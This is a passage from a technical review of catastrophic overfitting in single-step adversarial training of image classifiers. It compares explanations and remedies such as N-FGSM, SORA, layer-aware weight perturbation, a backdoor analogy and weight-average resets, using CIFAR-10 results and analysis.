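1. For each class, compute the FGSM perturbation of the grey image, using that class as the label.
2. Add the pattern for its own class to each training image, or subtract it, with equal probability.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted image and take an FGSM step of size $\epsilon$.
4. Train on the attacked image, with a penalty on the difference between the output probabilities for the clean and attacked versions.

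For more variety, the procedure also replaces some entries of each class pattern with random values. On CIFAR-10 it recomputes the patterns once every ten batches, which adds almost no compute, but the penalty needs an extra forward pass on the clean images. Pan and Yao measured 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and training took about 1.3 times as long as with FGSM. The penalty resembles the one in GAT, which improves robustness without treating label information specially, so it is unclear from the score alone how much the altered start contributes.

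### Choosing the length of the step

The right step size may differ between images and change during training. Earlier methods set it by reinforcement learning or from the size of the gradient. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets it for each image from the similarity between the starting noise and the gradient direction. Adding a full step produces a long perturbation if the noise already points along the gradient, but the two partly cancel if the noise points the other way. A fixed step is therefore too strong for some images and too weak for others. The comparison needs no extra pass through the network because the training step already has both the noise and the gradient.

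*SORA* attributes the problem to a fixed step length and calls the result epsilon overfitting. The paper reports attacks with forward and backward steps of many lengths on a network that had collapsed under FGSM training at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 forward and 6/255 backward but stayed high at 6/255 forward and 2/255 backward, so the network had become robust only at particular distances.

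SORA, the method, estimates how far the step should go from two gradients that single-step training can supply for free. One is the gradient $g$ at the random start, which the attack needs anyway. The other is the gradient $g'$ at the attacked image, which comes from extending the weight update's backward pass by one layer to reach the input. Let $p$ be the sign of $g$. The slope of the loss along the step is $\|g\|_1$ (the sum of the absolute entries of $g$) at the start and $p^\top g'$ at the end. SORA keeps a running average $v$ of the ratio $p^\top g'/\|g\|_1$ and sets the longest step for the next batch to

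$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a base step size. If $v$ is 1 or more, the slope isn't falling and SORA allows the maximum $\alpha_{\max}$.

The loss in the previous section rose by $0.05\,d\,(8-d)$ and peaked at $d=4$. Its slope is 0.4 at the start and 0.2 after two levels, so $v=0.5$. With $\alpha_0=2$, the formula gives $\alpha^*=4$, which is the peak. This is Newton's method in one dimension, which is why the paper's title calls the attack second-order. The match is rougher in training, because $v$ is an average over batches and the distance between the two gradients varies. SORA then draws a separate step between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for every colour value, so the network has no single recurring distance to overfit to.

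The cosine between the same two gradients, which *SORA* calls PertAlign, also gives an early warning of collapse. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure began to fall at the same point but requires computing an additional gradient. The share of abnormal examples changed later.

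### Larger radii, harder data and longer training

Most of these methods do well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is where researchers usually develop them. The main objection to repairing the step is that the repairs tend to stop working elsewhere. *Make Some Noise* reran several on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with these average accuracies under 50-step PGD, in per cent:

| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
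|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped random start | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kim and colleagues' several lengths | 33.01 | 13.11 | 1.88 |
| MultiGrad | 47.29 | 33.87 | 16.35 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.08 | 27.41 | 13.06 |
| N-FGSM | 48.12 | 36.43 | 27.67 |

MultiGrad collapsed in some runs at 16/255, so its average there has a standard deviation of nearly 12 points across runs. ZeroGrad avoided collapse only because the group chose a new threshold for each radius, and it was less than half as robust as N-FGSM.

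The informed starts fail at larger radii as well. In the LIET experiments, with 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, FGSM-PGI had 0.11% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and FGSM-UAP had 0.03%, compared with 22.50% for N-FGSM and 25.22% for LIET. A larger network can make them fail even at a smaller radius. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, FGSM-PGI fell from 26.76% with a ResNet-18 to 1.54% with a wide residual network, though the latter figure comes from a single run. The group that proposed LIET ran these tests of rival methods, and it used different settings for LIET at the two radii.

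N-FGSM has the best record of the repairs that add little computation, but it can still collapse. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) write in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that strong noise prevents the collapse only for smaller perturbations and that larger ones need an explicit penalty. They describe N-FGSM as prone to collapse in their own CIFAR-10 experiments, where its results varied widely. Their remedy returns to changing the network. They combine training on a single-step attack with a guaranteed upper bound on the loss, which they compute by passing a range of possible values through each layer. This prevented the collapse in common single-step settings but matched five-step PGD training in only some of them.

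The N-FGSM group responds by adjusting the noise or the step. Its default settings worked in most experiments, but the group had to raise the noise range to three times the radius on SVHN at 12/255, and to four times for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. With the wide network on SVHN, a shorter step worked better than more noise. On ImageNet at 6/255, the group used a step of 4/255. Needing to search for such settings weakens the claim that the repair adds no computation, since every failed run uses up some of the computation that single-step training saves.

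N-FGSM did not collapse at 8/255 under a long training schedule that makes the clipped random start fail. It did show robust overfitting, with robust accuracy falling from 48.48% at the best epoch to 36.56% at the last. Golgooni and colleagues also report robust overfitting for ZeroGrad and MultiGrad when training continues after the learning rate drops.

*SORA* addresses the complaint about tuning most directly. It reports that one fixed set of hyperparameters prevented the collapse on every dataset and network tested, including medical images, while matching or exceeding the robustness of earlier methods. Pan and Yao's benchmark doesn't include SORA, so the comparison still relies on experiments by the group that designed SORA.

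## Third explanation: the network learns to recognise the attack

A third explanation is that the collapse comes from what the network learns, rather than from a failure of the attack, which repairs to the step are meant to fix. On this view, the network lowers its training loss by predicting the label from the perturbation instead of the image, as in label leaking.

### Perturbations for the wrong label

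*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* calls this self-fitting, because the network fits information from its own gradients. In its experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM collapsed at epoch 23 at radius 8/255 and at epoch 10 at 16/255. Each image was then given a random label and perturbed with the FGSM step that should make the network less likely to predict that label. A normal network would predict the random label for fewer than 10% of the perturbed images, but after the collapse at 16/255, the network predicted it for more than 90%.

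At 8/255 the figure reached only about 40%, and roughly ten points of that come from images whose random label happened to be correct. But this is a hard test, because the photograph and the perturbation usually point to different classes. When both pointed to the correct class, the collapsed network classified 99.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 75.9% of clean ones. So the perturbation helps at this radius too. (This clashes with the account of Pan, who attributes the collapse to drifting weights and describes the attack as having no effect afterwards.)

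The network's accuracy on the random labels kept rising for many epochs after the collapse began. The network may therefore have learned to read the label from the perturbation partly as a result of the collapse.

If self-fitting is the cause, a better starting point should not prevent the collapse, because the final step still contains label information. The group tested this at a radius of 16/255 by running seven steps of PGD before each single step. The network sometimes regained robustness but eventually collapsed. Multi-step training at the same radius also collapsed when each step was 12/255 or larger, regardless of the number of steps.

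The remedy, on this explanation, is to stop the network from using the label information. The group thinks penalties such as GradAlign already do this. When the group replaced GradAlign's random nearby point with the FGSM example, the penalty no longer prevented the collapse. They suggest the network could exploit the label information in that example.

### Inducing a collapse

The random-label test describes networks that have already collapsed. To study what makes them collapse, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, changed the training data. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own coarse pattern $v(y)$, with an entry of $+1$ or $-1$ for every colour value, and added it to all the images of that class:

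$$\tilde x = x+\beta\,v(y).$$

The strength $\beta$ is the number of levels by which the pattern shifts each colour value. The pattern is in the image before any attack, reveals the label, and is very easy to learn.

They then trained a small residual network with FGSM, using three random seeds for each setting. At radii of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on unaltered photographs does not collapse. The result with the added patterns depended on their strength:

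- When $\beta$ was much smaller than the radius, the network ignored the patterns and robust accuracy stayed about the same as on unaltered photographs.
- When $\beta$ was much larger than the radius, the network relied on the patterns and robust accuracy was high.
- When $\beta$ was close to the radius, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

A two-class version of the problem shows why the middle case is special. Add $\beta u$ to the images of one class and subtract it from the images of the other, where $u$ is a pattern of length 1. A classifier that looks only for the pattern computes

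$$u\cdot\tilde x=u\cdot x+y\beta,\qquad y=\pm1.$$

The photograph may resemble the pattern slightly, so $u\cdot x$ can lie anywhere between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. In the worst case, the photograph cancels $\gamma$ of the pattern's strength, and the classifier is robust only up to an $\ell_2$ radius of $\beta-\gamma$. With $\beta=8$ and $\gamma=3$, the pattern alone is enough at radius 5, but at radius 6 the network also has to use the photograph, which is harder to learn from.

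Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by showing them images with the correct patterns, with no patterns, and with the patterns swapped between classes. The patterns had a strength of 8/255 and the training radius was 6/255. A network with ordinary, non-adversarial training was nearly perfect with the correct patterns, no better than chance without them, and almost always wrong when they were swapped, so it had learned nothing useful from the photographs. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM-trained network did the same until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to behave like the ordinary network.

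The curvature of the loss rose steeply in the first epochs under both PGD and FGSM training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it rose sharply at the collapse and ended 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that the network becomes more nonlinear because it has to combine the pattern with features of the photograph. PGD training limits this curvature, but FGSM does not respond to it and begins to fail as an attack. Training then no longer rewards the harder features, and the network returns to the easy ones. This proposal offers a reason for the curvature, which the first explanation lacked.

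A control experiment supports the proposal. The group removed anything resembling the patterns from each photograph, which made $\gamma$ zero, and then added the patterns as before. The network could now rely on either the pattern or the photograph without combining them. Training did not collapse at any combination of strength and radius the group had used, and curvature stayed low.

These experiments give stronger evidence about cause than measurements of curvature, which show only that curvature changes along with robustness. The researchers varied $\beta$ and kept the network, radius and training schedule the same, so the change in the data must have produced the change in the outcome. The results also rule out the idea that any added pattern disrupts training, since the strongest patterns did no harm.

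The group induced collapses on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and also with a wide residual network and with random patterns. They also induced collapse with l-2 perturbations at a radius of 1.5, but not at 1. On the ImageNet subset, even 50-step PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack showed that the network was no longer robust. Checking a training run with PGD could therefore miss such a collapse.

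### From artificial patterns to real photographs

The injected patterns show that a certain kind of feature can cause a collapse, but not that such features cause the usual collapse at 8/255 on unaltered images. Real photographs contain no simple pattern that reveals the label every time, and the group did not identify a natural feature that plays the same role. They still argue that features are the most likely cause in general, partly because curvature rises in the same two phases on unaltered CIFAR-10. This is weak support, since other explanations involving curvature are also compatible with it.

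Removing features from real photographs gives better evidence. When the group filtered the finest detail out of CIFAR-10, FGSM training at 8/255 no longer collapsed. Robust accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 0.0% on the original images and 49.7% for PGD training on the filtered ones. Clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.1%. Something in the fine detail evidently contributes to the collapse at this radius. But at 16/255 no amount of filtering helped, so editing the data is at most a partial remedy.

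These results do not obviously fit with self-fitting. Before the induced collapse, FGSM perturbations partly resembled the injected patterns. Afterwards, the resemblance was no greater than between two random vectors, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the perturbations' directions meaningless. The self-fitting group found that perturbations after a collapse contain a lot of information about the label. Both groups could be right if the network encodes the label in fine-grained noise unrelated to the injected patterns. The perturbations did become much finer-grained after the induced collapse. A random-label test on these networks would help to settle the question.

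### Distortion in the early layers

If a network recognises perturbations, some of its weights must be responsible. The self-fitting group looked for them in the first layer of a collapsed ResNet-18, which has 64 channels, each the output of one filter. When they switched off the channel whose output varied most, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, switching off the corresponding channel reduced FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. When they continued training the collapsed network without the channel, it regained robustness to PGD for some epochs and then collapsed again, so other weights can evidently take over the channel's role.

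Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, examined the rest of the network. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18 with random-start FGSM at 16/255 and measured how much the loss changed when they added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. At peak robustness, the early layers were less sensitive to this noise than the later ones. When the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first and ended up the most distorted. The largest singular values of their filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

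Lin and colleagues attribute this to large weights in these layers, which they associate with pseudo-robust shortcuts. To test this, they deleted weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Deleting small weights made almost no difference. Deleting the largest 10% lowered FGSM accuracy by 22 points and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%. Deleting large weights from the last layers had less effect. The fall in FGSM accuracy is good evidence that the large early weights sustain the false robustness, but PGD accuracy rose too little to show that the network had any underlying real robustness.

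Their remedy, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), disturbs the weights throughout training so that no shortcut can settle. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, by an amount that shrinks with depth. For layer $l$ of $L$, the amount is

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{0.3}\right),$$

where $\beta$ here sets the overall size. In a network of 17 layers, the first layer gets the full amount, the fifth about 16% of it and the last less than 1%. The backward pass that computes the attack on the image also supplies the gradients for the weights, so LAP adds only about 7% to the training time. The group measured these accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

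| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 42.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same with LAP | 43.14 | 15.69 | 8.04 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21 | 18.58 | 0.00 |
| The same with LAP | 44.97 | 19.55 | 8.85 |
| PGD-10 | 46.37 | 21.98 | 10.88 |

LAP prevented every collapse in the table, but Lin and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each base method and radius. Random changes to the weights also prevented the collapse at 16/255, though robust accuracy was lower, at 11.22%. LAP's success therefore doesn't show that shortcuts cause the collapse, because disturbing the weights could help for other reasons.

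Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, treats the shortcuts as one case of a broader tendency of networks to over-memorise particular training patterns. It also reports this tendency in ordinary and robust overfitting.

### Forgetting what classes share

Wheels help distinguish a car or a truck from a frog, but not a car from a truck. Wei and colleagues measured how much a network relies on such cross-class features. For each class, they recorded how much every feature in the last layer contributed to that class's score on attacked images. They then computed the cosine similarity of these contributions between classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes, the total can be at most 90.

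In their multi-step training run, this score fell from 25.6, when the network was most robust, to 9.0 at the end, as robust overfitting set in. After a collapse in single-step training it was 2.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting cross-class features is one of the mechanisms behind catastrophic overfitting. The finding fits the induced collapses, in which the network dropped the harder features and kept the easy ones. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a network that has lost its robustness might well score low on attacked images whatever the cause.

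The remedy would be soft labels, which give some probability to similar classes and so penalise shared features less. Wei and colleagues found that training with soft labels preserved cross-class features and reduced robust overfitting, but they did not test whether it prevents catastrophic overfitting.

### The collapse as a weak backdoor

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the network learns to link it to a chosen class. Data owners can use the same trick to protect their images. They add a different pattern to each class and leave the labels correct, so a network trained on the images learns the patterns instead of the content. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that catastrophic overfitting is a weaker version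 of this second case. FGSM supplies the triggers, but they are weak enough that the network still learns from the content, which would explain why clean accuracy stays fairly high.

To look for triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised the network when new perturbations resembled the average for their class. With this penalty, random-start FGSM at 16/255 no longer collapsed on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.00% to 14.76%. They take this as proof that class-specific triggers exist. Their other measurements fit the theory less well, because perturbations from a healthy network differed clearly between classes, while those from a collapsed network overlapped completely. They reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation. The random-label test is more direct evidence that the perturbations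 contain the label.

If the collapse resembles a backdoor, methods from backdoor research may also repair it. Zhao and colleagues took networks that had collapsed during training at 16/255, trained them for one epoch on clean images, and then resumed single-step training. When the clean epoch updated all the weights, all three runs ended up robust, with 15.11% accuracy under AutoAttack. Resetting the first few layers before the clean epoch worked about equally well. The repair takes little compute, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to come back. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* had reported a similar recovery in 2020, using a few batches of PGD training instead of clean images.

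For a more lasting repair, they penalise unusually large weights. Let $\bar w$ be the average absolute weight in a layer. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each weight $w$ adds

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w}-10\Big)\,|w-\bar w|$$

to the loss. If $\bar w=0.01$, a weight of 0.03 has an exponential factor of about 0.0003, so the penalty hardly affects it. For a weight of 0.13 the factor is about 7.4. At 16/255 this penalty prevented the collapse in all three runs with random-start FGSM and gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as LAP. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises all weights, did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the large weights made training unstable.

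Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty on images protected with class patterns. With patterns of strength 6/255, normal training reached only 10.05% accuracy on clean images, and the penalty raised this to 86.48%. The penalty therefore works on both problems, which is some of the better evidence that they share a mechanism. It was much less effective at 8/255, where accuracy was 46.57%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network can link stronger patterns to labels without unusually large weights, so the penalty has nothing to suppress.

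## Fourth explanation: the weights drift unseen by the training loss

Pan argues that the training loss is almost the same inside and outside the robust region, so the weights can drift out of it, and no gradient moves them back. Pan therefore disputes that collapse lowers the training loss, as it would if the network learned to predict the label from the perturbation.

### A collapse in steps of 100 batches

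Most training logs record robustness once per epoch. That is too coarse to follow a collapse: in one of Pan's runs with plain FGSM, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Pan therefore trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights $w$. The other was their exponential moving average $\bar w$, a separate copy that changes slightly after every batch and does not affect training:

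$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w.$$

Training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. Across one interval of 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the single step no longer pointed anywhere near the harmful perturbations. The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44 to 46% throughout, and their cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. (Before each test, Pan recomputed the statistics that the network uses to normalise its layers. With outdated statistics, the averaged network does no better than chance.)

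The cosine, measured every 50 batches, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped, which gave some warning. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a less useful warning, because Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs.

About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had classified most of these correctly by a small margin. In a second run with a different seed, images failed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

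The average of the weights would stay robust for a while after any sudden change, whatever the cause, so its robustness is less surprising than it looks. After 100 batches, only $1-0.9995^{100}$, or about 5%, of the average comes from the new weights. If the weights jumped once and stayed where they landed, the average would take about 1,800 batches, or nearly five epochs, to move 60% of the way there.

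Later epochs provide better evidence. Pan looked at 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark of Pan and Yao. In four of them, the average of the weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights themselves, and in the other seven it did not collapse. This suggests that part of the harmful change cancels out over time. However, Pan counts a collapse only if accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch, so this test could miss an average that lost its robustness gradually. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

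### From the average to the collapsed weights

To test whether the training loss changes along with robustness, Pan took 12 pairs of saved weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w).$$

The network has the averaged weights at $\alpha=0$ and the current ones at $\alpha=1$. At each point along the line between them, Pan computed a new FGSM attack and measured the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy.

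For the pairs from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value, with the sharpest drop beginning at an $\alpha$ of 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every line and was no lower at the collapsed end. No barrier of high loss therefore separates the robust network from the collapsed one. Pan calls the direction between them "blind", meaning that movement along it changes the loss very little but robustness a great deal.

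The main weakness of this test is that each line starts at the averaged weights, although Pan describes the result as a comparison of the weights just before and just after the collapse. Averaging tends to lower the loss by itself, because it cancels some of the noise from individual updates. The loss of the current weights could therefore have fallen during the collapse without ending below the loss of the averaged weights. A line between the current weights before and after the collapse would avoid this problem.

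### Noise or a steady push

Pan explains the drift using the expected weight update, which along a direction $v$ is $-\tau\,\nabla L\cdot v$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L$ is the loss gradient. If the loss is flat along $v$, this is close to zero, and most of the movement comes from the random choice of images in each batch. Pan argues that averaging the weights cancels this random movement, so replacing the weights with their average restores robustness without disturbing what the network has learned.

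Pan presents the argument as informal, and one step doesn't work as written. Pan claims that the squared displacement of the weights grows in proportion to the number of updates $T$, while that of their average shrinks as $1/T$. The first claim holds for a random walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended. But the average position over such a walk has about a third of the final position's variance, so its squared displacement grows too. It shrinks as $1/T$ only if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, and then they don't drift away.

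A nearly flat loss doesn't rule out a steady push on the weights either. After $n$ updates, a constant push of size $b$ has moved the weights by $bn$, while random steps of size $\sigma$ have typically moved them by $\sigma\sqrt n$. A push only a tenth as large as the noise therefore moves the weights as far as the noise does after 100 updates, which is comparable to the roughly 75 updates that the steep part of the collapse took.

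The collapse came within the same three epochs for all three seeds, which also suggests a systematic drift rather than noise, although the shared learning-rate schedule might explain the timing. Pan writes that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which shifts the average too. The batch-by-batch measurements come from plain FGSM training, so they are poor evidence for a drift driven by noise.

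### Resetting to the average

Pan proposes a repair, called a guard, that replaces the weights with their average when robustness drops. After each epoch, the guard compares PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images with the best value so far. If accuracy is more than eight points lower, the guard copies $\bar w$ into $w$ and training continues. Resets are at least three epochs apart, and there are at most five. This is simpler than the earlier repair in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, which switched to PGD training for a few batches.

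Pan chose a threshold of eight points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, while every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. Two runs with the same seed were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of eight points, the guard reset the weights in time, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the guard acted one epoch later, and the network finished with 7.94%. By then the average contained too much of the collapsed weights to reset to safely.

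The guard runs on top of a single-step method that penalises the difference between the output scores for clean and attacked images. The penalty combines GAT's squared difference with NuAT's nuclear norm. Without the guard, two of the method's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, ending with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and over 92% on clean images. With the guard, none of four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, about level with multi-step training that also averages its weights. The scores were 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, but the guard never acted in those runs, so these results come from the underlying method alone.

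The guard adds no computation in this benchmark because the benchmark already measures PGD-10 accuracy after every epoch. The underlying method is slower than most single-step methods because it runs each image through the network three times per update. Training took 1.05 hours. The strongest methods that need two forward passes took 0.7 to 0.8 hours, and PGD took about two hours.

The four CIFAR-10 runs that avoided collapse are weaker evidence that the guard works than they seem, because it acted in only one of them. One of the other three avoided collapse without any resets, even though its seed had collapsed without the guard. Pan notes that even adding measurements to the code alters the sequence of random numbers and changes which seeds collapse. Pan also calculates that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The pair of runs that were identical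 until the reset is better evidence, because they differed only in when the guard acted.

Pan also tried several variations, mostly in single runs:

- Resetting at epoch 18 regardless of validation accuracy gave 49.99% under AutoAttack. This shows that the reset can work without a detector, though when small changes decide which runs collapse, another disturbance at epoch 18 might have worked too.
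- Pulling the weights gently towards their average throughout training worked with four seeds out of five. A stronger pull ruined training.
- Adding the guard to plain FGSM training gave 38.34%, about what averaging alone achieves. The average was losing robustness as well, and without a limit on resets the guard acted 68 times in 100 epochs.

The guard also relies on validation accuracy to detect the collapse. One unguarded run kept 59.2% accuracy on the validation images under PGD-10, but its accuracy on test images was 25.6% under PGD-50 and under 8% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the protocol, since Pan and Yao set the validation images aside before training begins. The two PGD tests also used different numbers of steps, so gradient masking that defeats ten steps but not fifty could explain at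 least part of the gap. Running the same attack on both sets of images would test this.

### Growth in a mixed second derivative

Another account also looks at the weights, but it attributes the collapse to a strong interaction between weights and inputs instead of a weak gradient. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, blames rapid growth in the mixed Hessian. This is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to one input and one weight:

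$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial\theta_j}.$$

Each entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much the slope for colour value $i$ changes when weight $j$ changes. Updating the weights by $\Delta\theta$ changes the input gradient from $g$ to approximately $g+H\,\Delta\theta$.

Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.02 with respect to one colour value, and an update lowers one weight by 0.01. If the mixed derivative of the loss with respect to that colour value and weight is 1, the slope falls to 0.01 and FGSM still raises the colour value, but if it is 3, the slope falls to $-0.01$ and FGSM lowers the colour value. When $H$ is large, one update can reverse much of the attack. Golgooni and colleagues attributed such reversals to gradient entries close to zero, but a large mixed derivative would also make entries further from zero change sign.

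The same quantity affects the weights. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient that updates them is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)+H^\top\delta,$$

so as $H$ grows, the attack has more influence on each update. Large updates could then change the attack further.

$H$ describes how the input gradient changes when the weights change, whereas GradAlign compares input gradients at two nearby images with the weights fixed. Growth in $H$ is therefore not the same as the curvature that GradAlign penalises. For example, the loss $L=\theta x$ is linear in the input, but its mixed derivative is 1.

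To keep $H$ from growing, the ICML paper adds a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It reports that single-step training with this penalty matches or exceeds the robustness of multi-step training, and that the penalty also makes multi-step training more robust. The paper interprets the second result as evidence of a general principle, but the penalty could equally improve robustness for reasons unrelated to the collapse. Several other penalties on the network's outputs also prevent the collapse, so this penalty's success is weak evidence about the cause. The weights also often grow during a collapse, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw in their four-filter network, and this growth alone could increase $H$.

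### Whether the training loss falls

Of the four explanations, only weight drift predicts almost no change in the training loss. The others predict that it will fall. If the network reads the label from the perturbation, it should classify attacked images more easily. If the loss surface is curved, FGSM should land on harmless points. If the cause is the step's length or starting point, the network should adapt to the predictable step and handle it more easily.

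Even that prediction is hard to reconcile with Pan's description. Pan writes that after the collapse the FGSM step does nothing, so the network is effectively training on clean images. A network normally has a lower loss on clean images than on images altered by a working attack. The loss should therefore have dropped when the attack stopped working, unless something hid the drop.

Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a less than certain answer, probably hid part of the drift. Pan and Yao use a smoothing of 0.4 for every method in their benchmark, and Pan follows the same protocol. With ten classes, the target probability is 0.64 for the correct label and 0.04 for each of the others. The table compares the ordinary and smoothed losses when the network divides the remaining probability equally among the wrong labels.

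| Probability of correct label | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| 64% | 0.45 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2.46 |

The smoothed loss cannot go below 1.44. Raising the probability of the correct label from 30% to 40% lowers the ordinary loss by 24% but the smoothed loss by less than 8%, which is about the variation that Pan treats as flat. If the network becomes overconfident, the smoothed loss can even stay unchanged, because it is the same at 30% and at 90%. FGSM accuracy could therefore rise sharply while the training loss barely changes.

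Smoothing also undermines Pan's main example of a blind direction, in which a network grows more confident in its correct predictions without changing any of them. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient then shrinks towards zero, as Pan points out. With a smoothing of 0.4, the gradient for the correct label's score instead approaches 0.36 as confidence approaches 100%, so training counteracts overconfidence.

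Other experiments show clearer changes on training images, including the jump in FGSM accuracy that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli recorded. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) sorted attacked training images by their loss during random-start FGSM training. Most losses were between 1 and 3.5 early on, but the number of images with a loss below 0.5 grew gradually until the collapse. With label smoothing of 0.4, no image could have had a loss that low. A related method that starts from earlier perturbations did not collapse, and its losses followed a different pattern.

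This evidence makes it likely that the training loss falls in ordinary FGSM training, but it doesn't show that the fall causes the collapse. If the weights drifted until FGSM stopped working, accuracy under FGSM would rise as a result. Low losses gradually become more common before the collapse, which is stronger evidence, but some of that increase would happen in any network that is learning.

Pan's measurements count against the version of the learned-signal explanation in which the network immediately learns to identify almost every attacked image with the target confidence. In that case, the smoothed loss would have been close to 1.44. Starting from 1.9, for example, that would be a fall of 24%, far outside the measured range. But the checkpoints cover only about 600 batches after the collapse, and in the self-fitting experiments, networks kept getting better at reading the label for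 many epochs, so a weak signal that grows later is still possible.

### Which explanations fit together

The explanations based on curvature and learned features are the easiest to reconcile. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that the need to combine easy features with harder ones produces the curvature that makes FGSM fail.

Changing the step can interrupt the same sequence. When the group trained on its altered images with N-FGSM, stronger noise reduced the curvature and prevented the collapse. A stronger GradAlign penalty did the same. Both methods needed stronger settings as the added patterns became more useful to the network. One would expect this if the features create the pressure towards curvature and the step determines how easily the network can exploit that curvature.

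Part of the drift explanation also fits the evidence. Once FGSM stops working, the training loss contains little information about robustness, so it does little to push the weights back. That would explain why collapses often persist and why a reset can help. But the claim that noise causes the collapse does not fit. In the induced collapses, changing only the strength of the added patterns made training fail. Noise-driven drift could account for this only if the patterns made the harmful directions flat, and nobody has shown that they do.

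Two findings about where the damage occurs point to different layers but may be compatible. Lin and colleagues found that the early layers became distorted first and most. Pan found that eight large convolutions in the last two stages of the network contained 58% of the total squared change in the weights. But the eight largest convolutions in a standard ResNet-18 contain about nine tenths of all the weights. If these are the ones Pan measured, the weights there changed less on average than those in the rest of the network. Restoring the parts that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network, so no small group of layers accounts for the whole collapse.

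Researchers still disagree about whether the perturbations reveal the label after a collapse. Zhao and colleagues report that collapsed networks classify attacked training images at least as accurately as clean ones. On test images, one of their random-start networks was 76.6% accurate under FGSM and 80.8% accurate without it. Both results would be consistent with perturbations that reveal the label mainly on training images.

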